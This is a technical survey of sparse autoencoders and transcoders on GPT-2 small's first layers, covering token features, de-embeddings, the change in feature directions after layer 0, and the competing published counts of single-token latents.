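No comparable survey of GPT-2 small's early MLP outputs seems to exist. The autoencoders are public, in the Hugging Face collection and in OpenAI's release, but neither release includes a count of how many early MLP latents are interpretable or how many respond to single tokens. The documentation of the Hugging Face collection gives only the training data and the file names, and the experiments on GPT-2 small in Gao and colleagues' paper mostly concern the stream at layer 9.

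Even a good autoencoder for $m$ would describe only the result of the MLP's computation. It would not show which inputs produce a given latent, because 3,072 hidden neurons stand between the input and the output, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a sparse replacement for the whole MLP. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input $u$ and predicts the MLP's output:

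$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,u + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(u) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(u) - \mathrm{TC}(u) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The encoder row of each transcoder latent shows what the latent responds to in the input, and its decoder column shows what it adds to the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer of GPT-2 small. In a separate comparison, they trained transcoders and MLP-output autoencoders with 24,576 latents each on 60 million OpenWebText tokens. With a similar number of active latents, the transcoders raised GPT-2 small's loss no more than the autoencoders did. The comparison may favour transcoders somewhat, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both.

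Their test of interpretability used another model, Pythia-410M, at a layer well past the middle. They mixed 50 transcoder latents with 50 latents from an autoencoder trained on the MLP's input and rated each without knowing its origin. They found 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents interpretable. The two sets differed more in how many latents seemed to fire on one or two tokens regardless of context, with 16 from the autoencoder and six from the transcoder. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap suggests that, at least in that layer, token features are more common in what an MLP receives than in what it computes. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the first layers of GPT-2 small, where the result could be quite different.

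Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small. Each latent reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 latents for each block and 589,824 in total. The best version has 79 active latents and a token accuracy of 59%.

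This work reveals little about the early layers, because Goodfire studied only the task of completing a span of years and chose latents for their influence on one prompt's final token. The nine latents it describes in detail are numbered from 349,410 to 475,549. If the numbering runs through the blocks in order, which fits the one latent whose block is given, all nine lie in blocks 7 to 9. Even a survey of the early latents would not clearly show what the early MLPs write. A latent in block 0 has a separate decoder vector for each of the 12 MLPs, so the transcoder can use it to reproduce something the model computes much later.

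### Reading a latent from the weights

With an ordinary transcoder for the first MLP, researchers can estimate which tokens trigger a latent without running the model on any text. Let $f$ be the latent's encoder vector, $b$ its bias, and $s$ the factor by which the model rescales the stream before the MLP. Before the ReLU, the latent's activation is approximately

$$s\,(f \cdot t + f \cdot p + f \cdot a) + b.$$

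The term $f \cdot t$ is the direct effect of the current token. Multiplying $f$ by the whole embedding matrix gives this number for all 50,257 tokens at once. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list a de-embedding:

$$W_E^\top f.$$

A de-embedding ranks the tokens that turn a latent on, whereas Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens rank the predictions that the latent supports.

For one latent of the first MLP, the five highest-scoring tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that it generally fires on Polish surnames. "Eastern European surname endings" might be more accurate, since "chenko" is typically Ukrainian and "oglu" Turkic. When "kowski" appears, its embedding gives a large $f \cdot t$, which helps lift the sum above the latent's threshold. The latent groups several tokens that indicate the same thing, but it can still work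 from the current token alone, without the first half of the surname.

Other latents in the same transcoder have similar lists:

| Latent | Tokens near the top of its de-embedding |
|---|---|
| 16632 and 9188 | variants of the semicolon |
| 4012 | "All" |
| 1636 | "caught", "aught" |
| 5637 | "captured", "caught" |
| 10661 | "allegedly", "purportedly", "supposedly" |
| 13196 | "1973", "1971", "1967", "1966" |
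| 5870 | "unlocks", "upstairs", "downstairs" |
| 14006 | "kinson", "rahim", "LU" |

Most of these groups make sense by meaning or spelling, and resemble the groups in the layer 0 dictionary. The last two rows are harder to explain. The table is not a random sample, because Dunefsky and colleagues found these latents while tracing inputs to latents in block 8.

In those case studies, the researchers tried to work out what a block 8 latent represents without reading any text on which it fires. For latent 355, the current token contributed through the two semicolon latents, and earlier positions contributed through latents for years, an opening parenthesis and surnames. The researchers guessed that latent 355 fires on semicolons between citations in parentheses, then confirmed this by reading the texts. Knowing which of the first MLP's latents were active revealed so much of the text that most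 of the later studies prohibited using that information. According to the paper, this is because "MLP0 features tend to be single-token".

The year-completion task also supports the extended-embedding hypothesis. In block 10, the transcoder latents that vary most across years receive their strongest input from first-MLP latents, through head 9.1. The top de-embedding tokens of those first-MLP latents are two-digit numbers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because the vocabulary has only 100 such tokens. Head 9.1 therefore appears to read the year from the first MLP's output.

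However, de-embeddings leave out $f \cdot a$, so they cannot establish that the first MLP's latents respond only to single tokens. For example, a latent for the full name "Amanda" might fire on "anda" only when attention has brought in information from "Am". Its de-embedding would have "anda" near the top and no sign of "Am", so it would look like a single-token latent. A detokenizing MLP could produce the same kind of list as an MLP that ignores context. Dunefsky and colleagues expect little context in the first MLP because so little is available by then, but the attention latents in block 0 already track repeated tokens and topics.

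The lists ignore the threshold, so they can also make a latent look broader than it is, as at layer 0. For example, a latent that fires only on "allegedly" could still give "purportedly" a high score.

Transcoders can also lose context that the original MLPs use. Latent 235 in block 8, which at first looked like a latent for "caught", distinguishes the participle from the past tense. When Dunefsky and colleagues tried two short sentences, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all eight earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00, so the latent still responded to the word but distinguished the two forms less clearly. Because the MLPs were replaced together, the result does not show how much of the loss came from the first one. Replacing only that MLP would show whether its transcoder makes block 0 look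 less sensitive to context than it is.

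## What changes in the residual stream over layers 1 to 4?

From layer 1 onwards, a dictionary has to describe the embeddings plus everything the blocks have added. The table gives statistics for Bloom's first five dictionaries, from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with layer 9 for contrast. The last column shows the increase over GPT-2 small's normal loss. Bloom rounds the normal loss to 3.3, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the values.

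| Layer | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Live latents | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.07% | 80.0% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 96.97% | 86.3% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.77% | 97.7% | 0.14 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.05% | 100% | 0.15 |

Between layers 0 and 4, the number of active latents per token nearly triples, but the number of live latents grows by only about a fifth, from 19,700 to 24,000. The average live latent fires more often as a result, going from about once in 1,600 tokens to once in 725. Bloom's histograms in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* also show the main group of latents shifting towards higher firing rates with each layer. Bloom suggests that the activations may contain more features as depth increases, and that later layers may need larger dictionaries. A latent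 for one word can't fire more often than the word occurs, so the higher average suggests that more latents respond to something broader than a single word.

Some of this trend may come from the fixed sparsity penalty, which Bloom thought had less effect in later layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker penalty should also improve the reconstruction, but the variance explained falls at every layer up to 10. The penalty also poorly explains the change from layer 0 to layer 1, where the sum of the activations grows about ninefold, as one would expect from much longer vectors, but the number of active latents grows by only 20%. The residual stream itself probably becomes harder to reconstruct from 24,576 directions.

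Variance explained poorly predicts how much a dictionary's reconstruction error raises the loss. The layer 3 dictionary misses 3% of the variance and the layer 9 dictionary misses 8%, but the layer 3 dictionary raises the loss slightly more. Either the missing 3% includes information that the remaining nine blocks depend on, or those blocks amplify the error.

### Examples from layers 1 to 4

Latent 10255 at layer 1 seems to be a token-identity feature for "singular". According to Neuronpedia, it fires on 0.007% of tokens, and the output tokens it most promotes are "ities" (1.21), "ity" (1.09) and "singular" itself (0.97). The top entries for the "single" latent at layer 0 were all versions of "single", whereas the top two here are the endings that turn "singular" into "singularities" and "singularity", so the direction already supports a prediction of the next token. That fits the idea that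 the first block replaces the plain embedding with something more useful. However, this is only one latent, and other entries on its list, such as "theless", have no obvious connection with "singular".

Many other early latents fire on pieces of words. One is Bloom's layer 2 latent for a "c" split from the front of a word. At "c", GPT-2 small has no access to the rest of the word, so the latent cannot detect the split. It probably fires on the token "c" in general, or on "c" where the preceding text makes a new word likely.

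Bloom's other layer 2 example is a "President" latent that promotes the first names of presidents. It could be a short-context feature that fires when "President" is a title and a name is about to follow, or a token-identity feature, since "President" by itself makes a name likely. The list of promoted tokens is consistent with both.

A researcher can distinguish them by changing the preceding token. Let $f_i(a, b)$ be the activation of latent $i$ on token $b$ when token $a$ comes just before it, with the position and all earlier text held fixed. Replacing $a$ with another token $a'$ gives the ratio

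$$r_i = \frac{f_i(a', b)}{f_i(a, b)}.$$

A token-identity feature has a ratio near 1 for every replacement, while a bigram feature has a ratio of zero for almost all of them. A latent that tracks only the preceding token, like the attention latent that activates on any token after "Dave", also has a ratio of zero. The researcher must also change the current token to distinguish this kind of latent from a bigram feature.

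| Kind of feature | Current token changed | Preceding token changed | Only earlier tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | stops firing | keeps firing | keeps firing |
| Bigram | stops firing | stops firing | keeps firing |
| Preceding token only | keeps firing | stops firing | keeps firing |
| Short context | may stop | may stop | may stop |

"Kong" usually follows "Hong", so a latent for "Kong" and a latent for "Hong Kong" could have the same strongest examples. Changing "Hong" to "King" separates them. For the "President" latent, a researcher could replace the preceding word with "Vice". The new token has to replace the old one, because inserting or deleting a token would shift every later token and change its position embedding. Every ratio at layer 0 must be exactly 1, which gives a check on the code.

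Clear bigram features are hard to find among the published examples for these layers. The closest comes from *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, in which Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in neighbouring layers of Bloom's dictionaries that fire on the same tokens. It is latent 2979 in layer 1, labelled "references to the Communist Party". The two layer 0 latents that overlap with it most have labels about the Republican Party and about events that may include the word "party". Layer 0 latents cannot respond to a preceding "Republican" or "Communist", so these two probably fire on "Party" and "party". If latent 2979 fired only after "Communist", it would miss most of the tokens that activate them, and the overlap would be small. It may therefore fire on "party" in general. The labels come from GPT-3.5, and Balcells and colleagues warn that they are often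 inaccurate.

Dependence on context is easier to see in the "evidence" latents that Balcells and colleagues describe. Latent 24349 at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, scientific data and discussions of the causes of economic events. Latent 8314 at layer 4 fires mainly on "evidence" in court. According to the project's summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, the later latents detect the word in mutually exclusive contexts. By layer 4, then, some latents depend on both a single word and the subject of the text. Balcells and colleagues have no theory of how this specialisation happens.

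### The break in directions after layer 0

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared the directions in Bloom's dictionaries from one layer to the next. For a latent $i$ at layer $n$, the best match at the next layer has a cosine similarity of

$$\max_j\ \cos\!\left(d_i^{(n)},\, d_j^{(n+1)}\right),$$

where $d$ is a latent's decoder direction. With a threshold of 0.3, 86.8% of layer 0 latents have no match at layer 1, but only 16.0% of layer 1 latents have no match at layer 2. At later layers, 30% to 40% have none, so the step from layer 1 to layer 2 is the smoothest.

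The threshold is lenient, since a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, but chance matches are still unlikely. If the directions were random, the best match among 24,576 would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Separate training of the two dictionaries cannot explain the failure, because Bloom also trained the layer 1 and layer 2 dictionaries separately and most of their latents match.

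Dead latents could affect these percentages if the counts include them. At layer 0, where 20% of latents are dead, they make little difference. Even if none of them has a match, about 84% of the live latents also lack one. At layer 1, however, 16.6% of latents are dead and 16.0% lack a match, so nearly every live latent there may have a match at layer 2.

Cho and colleagues also compared the dictionaries as wholes. For each layer they took the 50 perpendicular directions that capture the most variation among the decoder vectors. These span a 50-dimensional subspace. To compare two subspaces, one finds the direction in each that lies closest to the other subspace and measures the angle between the two directions. One then repeats this among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are 50 angles. The alignment is the average of their cosines:

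$$\mathrm{align} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\theta_i.$$

On a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, the alignment between the main directions at layers 0 and 1 is 0.26. This is barely above the score of about 0.22 expected for two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. The alignment is 0.95 or 0.96 for each step from layer 1 to layer 5.

The alignment scores of 0.95 show that the dictionaries use the same part of the space from layer 1 onwards. They don't show that each latent keeps its direction, because the score would still be 1 if every direction rotated within the same 50 dimensions.

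The break is less sharp in Gemma 2 2B, which Cho and colleagues used for comparison. There, 82.8% of layer 0 latents have no match at the next layer, and neither do 51.9% of layer 1 latents. The alignment is 0.23 from layer 0 to layer 1 and between 0.34 and 0.42 over the next four steps. The directions change most at the first of these steps, but they keep changing much more afterward than they do in GPT-2 small.

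### What the break separates

Cho and colleagues say the break is consistent with layer 0 encoding token identity before attention moves information between positions. Layer 0 does come before the first attention layer, but it also comes before the first MLP. The MLP could cause the break by writing the token's identity again in new directions, without any information from other positions. McDougall and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, since GPT-2 small hardly needed the original embedding after the first block.

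A rough calculation shows why the directions would fail to match. The sum of activations suggests that stream vectors are about nine times longer at layer 1 than at layer 0. If the first block's contribution is perpendicular to the embedding, the cosine between a token's vectors at the two layers is about

$$\frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11.$$

That is far below the threshold of 0.3, so a layer 0 latent and a layer 1 latent for "panic" could fire on exactly the same tokens and still count as unmatched. The break separates the embedding table from the first block's output, and does not by itself show that the features on either side differ.

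OpenAI's dictionary for the stream between the first attention layer and the first MLP could help locate the change. If its directions resemble Bloom's layer 0 directions, the MLP causes most of the change. OpenAI trained with TopK and Bloom with a sparsity penalty, so a fair comparison would need dictionaries trained the same way.

Latents for single tokens keep more of their direction from layer 0 to layer 1 than other latents. Cho and colleagues compared each layer 0 latent's similarity to layer 1 with the similarity between random pairs of vectors. Single-token latents were 10.7 standard deviations above the random average, and the others were 4.0 above it. They treat both results as significant. But if the comparison uses the best match in the dictionary, a random direction would also score about 4, because that is roughly how far above average the highest of 24,576 random similarities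 would be. In that case, the single-token latents retain a trace of the embedding, while the others retain almost nothing.

### Matching latents by when they fire

Matching latents by when they fire avoids the problem with comparing their directions. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of texts, through GPT-2 small and Bloom's dictionaries. They then calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in neighbouring layers. They had first tried decoder cosine similarity but dropped it after unpromising early results. One reason they give is that the organisation of the stream may change between layers.

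One chain of latents for "panic" runs from layer 0 past layer 5. The table lists the first five latents in the chain and each one's correlation with the next.

| Layer | Latent | Correlation with next | GPT-3.5 label, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21891 | 0.97 | panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 19235 | 0.99 | intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 20272 | 0.99 | the word "panic" |
| 3 | 18762 | 0.99 | fear or distress |
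| 4 | 17895 | 0.98 | urgency or crisis |

The correlations show that the latents in this chain fire on nearly the same tokens, and in similar proportion, throughout, even though their labels suggest that the feature develops from a word into an emotion and then into a sense of crisis. The chain also continues from layer 0 to layer 1, as do latents for the tokens "pad" and "ria", which each have a correlation of about 0.99. At least some features therefore survive the first block, even though most directions have no match.

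How many latents survive from one layer to the next depends on the threshold. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as surviving if its correlation with a latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in later layers. They chose 0.95 by showing an experimenter pairs of labels and asking whether the meanings were equivalent. Some of the labels are wrong, so equivalent latents can look different. This would push the threshold up and make latents seem less persistent than they are.

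Some latents disappear because the next dictionary groups the same tokens differently. For example, latents 303 and 7012 at layer 0 almost never fire without latent 17435 at layer 1, which fires on the word "Life". One layer 0 label includes organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other includes MetLife Stadium and Half-Life. Neither "MetLife" nor "Half-Life" has a space before "Life", so the two layer 0 latents probably represent the token with and without a leading space, while the layer 1 latent covers both.

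Balcells and colleagues compare this pattern to an OR gate and find others that resemble AND gates. The layer 2 latent for "lamb" (latent 1218) almost never fires unless a layer 1 latent for sheep and another for "Lamb" are both active. This may not be a computation that combines two pieces of information, because the current token alone could determine whether each of the three latents fires. If the sheep latent covers several animal words and the "Lamb" latent covers several forms of "lamb", any latent for the tokens they share will show the same pattern.

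Co-firing also does not show whether an earlier latent causes a later one to fire. To test this, Balcells and colleagues set one latent to zero, kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, and measured the change at the next layer. Pairs with higher correlations showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. They note that this method misses a causal link when a second latent keeps the later one firing after the first is set to zero.

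They also checked whether features that seem to disappear are still in the stream but missing from the next dictionary. They projected the next dictionary's reconstruction error onto the old latent's direction and found no sign of the missing features. This is reasonable evidence that the features are gone from the stream when the comparison starts at layer 1 or later, where directions are fairly stable. At the first step, the check would miss a feature that the first block had rewritten in a new direction.

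### Results from other models and a shared dictionary

Matching by weights has also failed in the early layers of another model. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) paired the latents of dictionaries for adjacent layers of Gemma 2 one to one, choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference in weights. A language model then compared the two labels in each pair. It rated almost no pairs in the first layers as having the same meaning, and the share of pairs that it rated as matching began to rise only after layer 10.

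Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failure to match latents across Gemma 2's early layers mainly to differences in the number of active latents per token between neighbouring dictionaries. That number also varies in GPT-2 small, rising from 12 to 33 over the first five dictionaries. The failure in Gemma 2 lasts for ten layers, so a single break at the first block can't account for it. The label comparison may also exaggerate the failure. A judge who saw only "fear or distress" and "urgency or crisis" would probably have rejected the match between two of the "panic" latents. Balagansky and colleagues found that paired latents in the first layers still fired together some of the time, which suggests that part of the failure lies in the labels.

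Even where directions are stable, two latents with a low cosine can still be connected. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested this in the middle of Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a latent in the stream and a latent in an MLP's output together predict a latent in the stream after that MLP (the target). They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, neither of the first two latents had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. With a cut-off of 0.4, the figure was still 62.1%. Cho and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 would miss fewer cases, but a latent with no match at that threshold could still influence later latents.

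Training one dictionary on all layers removes the need to match latents between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) did this for several models, including GPT-2 small, in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They treated the vector after each block as a separate training example, and expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards. Over a large sample of text, most latents were active at several layers, but for any given token a latent was often active at only one.

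This is compatible with the "panic" chain, where latents fire on the same word at every layer, if the stream continues to represent "panic" while the direction that represents it drifts. Each latent in the chain belongs to a different dictionary and can have its own direction. In a shared dictionary, the same latent stays active only if the direction barely moves and the latent remains among the 32 strongest at each layer. Lawson and colleagues found such drift in Pythia-70M, where an autoencoder trained on the stream after the first block left 7% of the variance unexplained there and 38% one block later.

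The evidence for GPT-2 small is weaker because the shared dictionary raises the model's loss by an average of 0.76, several times as much as any of Bloom's dictionaries. Lawson and colleagues also left out the input embeddings, so their dictionary starts at layer 1 and can't be used to test the break before that layer. A dictionary that included the embeddings could show whether any latent fires on the same token both before and after the first block.

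## How many early features are token features, and does the training method produce them?

The examples from layers 1 to 4 show that token features exist there, but not how common they are. Published estimates for GPT-2 small differ widely, even for the same dictionary. In Bloom's layer 8 dictionary of 24,576 latents, Cho and colleagues count only one single-token feature. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the same latents (about 8,600 to 11,100) mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Both groups look for latents tied to one token, but they test for them differently.

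### The strict count

Cho and colleagues call a latent a single-token feature if one vocabulary item and its variants dominate its activations. They apply up to three tests to the 20 strongest activations that Neuronpedia lists for each latent.

The gap ratio compares the two strongest activations, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}.$$

A gap of 0.3 means that the second activation is 30% weaker than the first. Purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent token takes up:

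$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{\text{number of places held by } t}{20}.$$

Capitalization and leading spaces don't affect purity, and inflected forms such as "follows" count together with "follow". The complete-word rule requires the token to begin with a space. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space before a word to the word's first token, so the rule excludes fragments from the middle or end of a word.

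The table shows how the count changes with the thresholds. The last column gives the share of latents whose Neuronpedia label contains the top token.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Latents | Published percentage | Share of all 12 dictionaries | Label contains the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% | 61% |
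| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% | 81% |

Cho and colleagues searched Bloom's dictionaries for all 12 layers, which have 294,912 latents in total, but calculated their published percentages by dividing the counts by the 24,576 latents of one layer. They state this in their methods, but a reader who sees only "29.2%" could easily take it for the share of all the latents examined that are single-token features. The correct share is 2.4%.

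Cho and colleagues also give a count by layer for the 364 latents in the third row, which they use in the rest of their analysis. Layer 0 has 331 of them, or 1.35% of its dictionary. Layers 1 to 4 have 17, 4, 3 and 2, and the other seven layers have 7 in total. They don't give counts by layer for the looser thresholds. The 7,171 latents would make up 29.2% of layer 0's dictionary if they were all in that layer, or 2.4% of every layer's dictionary if they were spread evenly.

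Even the figure of 331 is hard to interpret. In a broad sense, nearly all of the roughly 19,700 live latents at layer 0 are token features, since only about 50 appear to be positional. But fewer than 2% of the live latents pass the strict tests.

### A perfect token feature can fail the gap test

Suppose that a latent fires with a strength of 10 on every "follow" and never on anything else. Its 20 strongest activations all come from "follow", so its purity is 1. They are also all equal, so its gap is

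$$\frac{10 - 10}{10} = 0.$$

The latent fails the test, although it is a very clear token-identity feature. A latent with an activation of 10 on one "follow" and 7 on the others would pass.

This would happen often at layer 0. Position hardly changes a token latent's activation there, so two occurrences of the same token have almost equal activations. A latent would usually pass only if its strongest activation came from a token that appears just once in the list.

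The gap test works better if the list contains each vocabulary item only once, with its highest activation. The gap between the first two entries then measures how far the top token is ahead of the second. Cho and colleagues seem to intend this, since they describe single-token features as responding strongly to one token and weakly to others. But purity depends on counting repeated tokens, and a list without repeats would rarely have 12 forms of one word among its 20 entries.

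Their examples do not show which kind of list they used. In a list with 20 places, purity has to be a multiple of 0.05, but seven of the eight published examples have other values, such as 0.87 for the "Manhattan" latent. Some lists may have fewer than 20 places, or the calculation may differ from the formula.

The gap test may also explain why few single-token features are for very common tokens. Cho and colleagues find that 66.5% of the single-token features at layer 0 are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, compared with 26.7% of the other latents. Only 5.7% are for the 1,000 most common tokens, compared with 20.4% of the others. They suggest that mid-frequency tokens are common enough to have their own latents, while function words depend more on context. But if the lists include repeats, a very common token will usually fill several places with nearly equal activations,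 and its latent will fail the gap test even if it responds only to that token.

Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative. In a simulation with random activations over 20 tokens, the gap exceeded 0.77 in 1% of cases. Random activations would pass the much lower threshold of 0.3 far more often, so the other two tests must make the count strict.

Gao and colleagues use a measure that gives the perfect "follow" latent the right score. For each latent $i$ they take its average squared activation on each vocabulary item $v$ and divide by the total, which gives shares $\tilde{A}_{i,v}$ that add up to one. The effective number of tokens is

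$$m_i = \exp\left(-\sum_v \tilde{A}_{i,v} \log \tilde{A}_{i,v}\right).$$

A latent that fires only on "follow" has an effective number of 1, and one that fires equally on $k$ tokens has an effective number of $k$. In the later-layer autoencoder that Gao and colleagues examined, the latents form two loose groups. About 25% lie mostly in one quarter of the dimensions and have effective numbers below 100. The rest sometimes reach 1,000. A latent with an effective number below 100 may still fire on dozens of tokens, so the 25% is not a count of single-token features. The same measure could give a count for layers 0 to 4, but nobody seems to have published one.

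### What the complete-word rule removes

Adding the complete-word rule reduces the number of candidates from 4,227 to 364, a 91% drop. This is surprising because well over half of GPT-2's vocabulary entries begin with a space, so the rule would remove fewer than half of the candidates if they resembled the vocabulary.

Judging by their labels, most of the removed latents were probably no less specific than the rest. The label contains the top token for 61% of the candidates before the rule and 64% afterwards, so the share among the 3,863 removed latents must be about 61%. By this measure, the rule hardly improves the selection, and it probably discards more than 2,000 latents whose labels contain their top token.

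Many of the discarded latents may represent word fragments, such as the "anda" in "Amanda" or Bloom's "c". These are also token-identity features, since the model receives "anda" as one token, just as it receives "follow". The rule makes sense for counting latents that represent whole words, but not for counting those that represent tokens. It also excludes punctuation and any word without a space before it, such as one that follows a quotation mark.

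A problem with the data could also contribute. The strict count gave 364 latents on the original export of the activation lists, which used the top 20 activations. Cho and colleagues repeated the count on a newer export and found 219 latents with the top 5 activations, 171 with the top 7 and 164 with the top 10. The length of the list can affect only the purity, not the gap or the complete-word rule. Cho and colleagues say the two exports are not on a common scale. If the original export sometimes lost leading spaces, the rule would remove complete words by mistake. Comparing the stored tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary would show whether the export lost spaces.

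### Counting the latents that respond to a token by itself

While browsing Neuronpedia, Dooms and Wilhelm noticed that the vast majority of features seemed to depend on tokens rather than context. To test this, they gave GPT-2 small single tokens, each preceded only by a beginning-of-text marker, and recorded which features fired. They call a token presented this way a unigram.

In Bloom's layer 8 dictionary, 76% of latents fire on at least one unigram. Dooms and Wilhelm checked whether these unigrams predict where the latents fire in ordinary text. The strongest unigram did so for 39% of these latents, and at least one unigram did for 66%. That is about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary, and the published estimate of 35% to 45% lies between them.

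They also estimate that almost 70% of latents reconstruct common bigrams. This group must overlap with the unigram group, because a latent that fires on "York" by itself will usually also fire on "New York". The 70% therefore includes latents that don't need a particular preceding token.

Dooms and Wilhelm checked the estimate by classifying the first 21 latents of the dictionary by hand. Nine each matched a single token, such as "Pier", "told" or "recipe", and four matched collections of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Three matched collections of bigrams, like the "s" after a number in "20s". The other five depended at least partly on wider context or were unclear. Nine out of 21 is 43%, which agrees with their estimate, but a sample this small is also compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

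The unigram test is easier to pass than Cho and colleagues' tests, because a latent that fires on a token presented alone may not fire on it in most sentences, or may fire on many other tokens too. At layer 0 the test would be almost useless, because nearly every live latent that isn't positional would pass.

The main evidence comes from layer 8, with some from layers 5 to 11, so any figure for layers 1 to 4 is an inference. The share of token features is probably higher in those early layers. Dooms and Wilhelm observed that unigrams mostly activate latents in early layers, while bigrams mostly activate latents in later ones. Their latents at layer 5 also need fewer preceding tokens to fire than those at layer 10. Gao and colleagues found that latents in earlier layers of GPT-2 small are easier to describe as token patterns. These findings don't give a percentage for the early layers, and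 the share need not rise steadily towards layer 0.

### Why common tokens take up so much of the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the large share of token latents to the autoencoders' training data. In OpenWebText, about 2,000 n-grams (short sequences of tokens) occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one. The autoencoder therefore constantly receives vectors for common sequences such as "of the", but almost never receives them for most others.

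Earlier context usually doesn't change the vectors a great deal, which makes the frequency of short n-grams more important. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a long prompt with the vector for only its last few tokens, and found that in GPT-2 small the last three tokens generally give a good approximation at every layer. They also compared the final vectors of about 38,000 prompts with the vectors for every unigram. In every layer and model they tested, the closest match was the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such a match would almost never happen by chance.

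A dictionary with a limited number of latents therefore gains the most by memorising common tokens and short sequences. The loss function shows why. Because the sparsity penalty shrinks the best activation from $s$ to $s - \lambda/2$, adding a latent for a component of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $(s - \lambda/2)^2$ whenever the component is present. If it is present on a fraction $q$ of tokens, the average saving is

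$$q\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

In an invented example with $\lambda = 2$, one component represents a word and has a strength of 10 on one token in 1,000, so it saves $0.001 \times 81 = 0.081$. Another represents a topic and has a strength of 3 on one token in 100, so it saves $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$. The topic is present ten times as often but saves only about half as much, because the saving grows with the square of the strength.

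The published measurements fit this explanation. In Bloom's dictionaries for layers 5, 8 and 11, the reconstruction error is lower for more frequent tokens, and fewer latents fire on them. The most common tokens tend to have their own latents, while rarer ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. The same relationship holds for bigrams but is weaker.

This evidence is correlational. GPT-2 small may represent common tokens in a way that is easier to reconstruct, regardless of how often the autoencoder sees them. Training one dictionary on ordinary text and another on text resampled to make the n-gram frequencies more equal would separate the two explanations. Under the formula, even a frequent token's latent is valuable only if the token's component in the stream is strong, and that strength comes from GPT-2 small.

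### Moving the tokens into a lookup table

If token latents exist because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the token's component, a dictionary that gets this component for free should have fewer of them. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. They call the result a tokenized SAE:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x_t - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

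$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the stream vector at a position whose current token is $t$. The encoder is unchanged. The decoder adds the table's vector for $t$ to its output, so the latents only have to supply the remainder. Each entry in the table starts as half of the vector that GPT-2 small produces for that token by itself, and is then adjusted during training.

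At layer 8, tokenized dictionaries with 12,288 latents reconstructed the residual stream as well as ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active latents. At layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary dictionaries' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. When Dooms and Wilhelm presented each token by itself, fewer than 5% of the latents fired on any single unigram. The technique's drawback is dead latents, which made up 10% to 50% of the dictionaries for layers 5 to 10 and were most common in the earlier of these layers.

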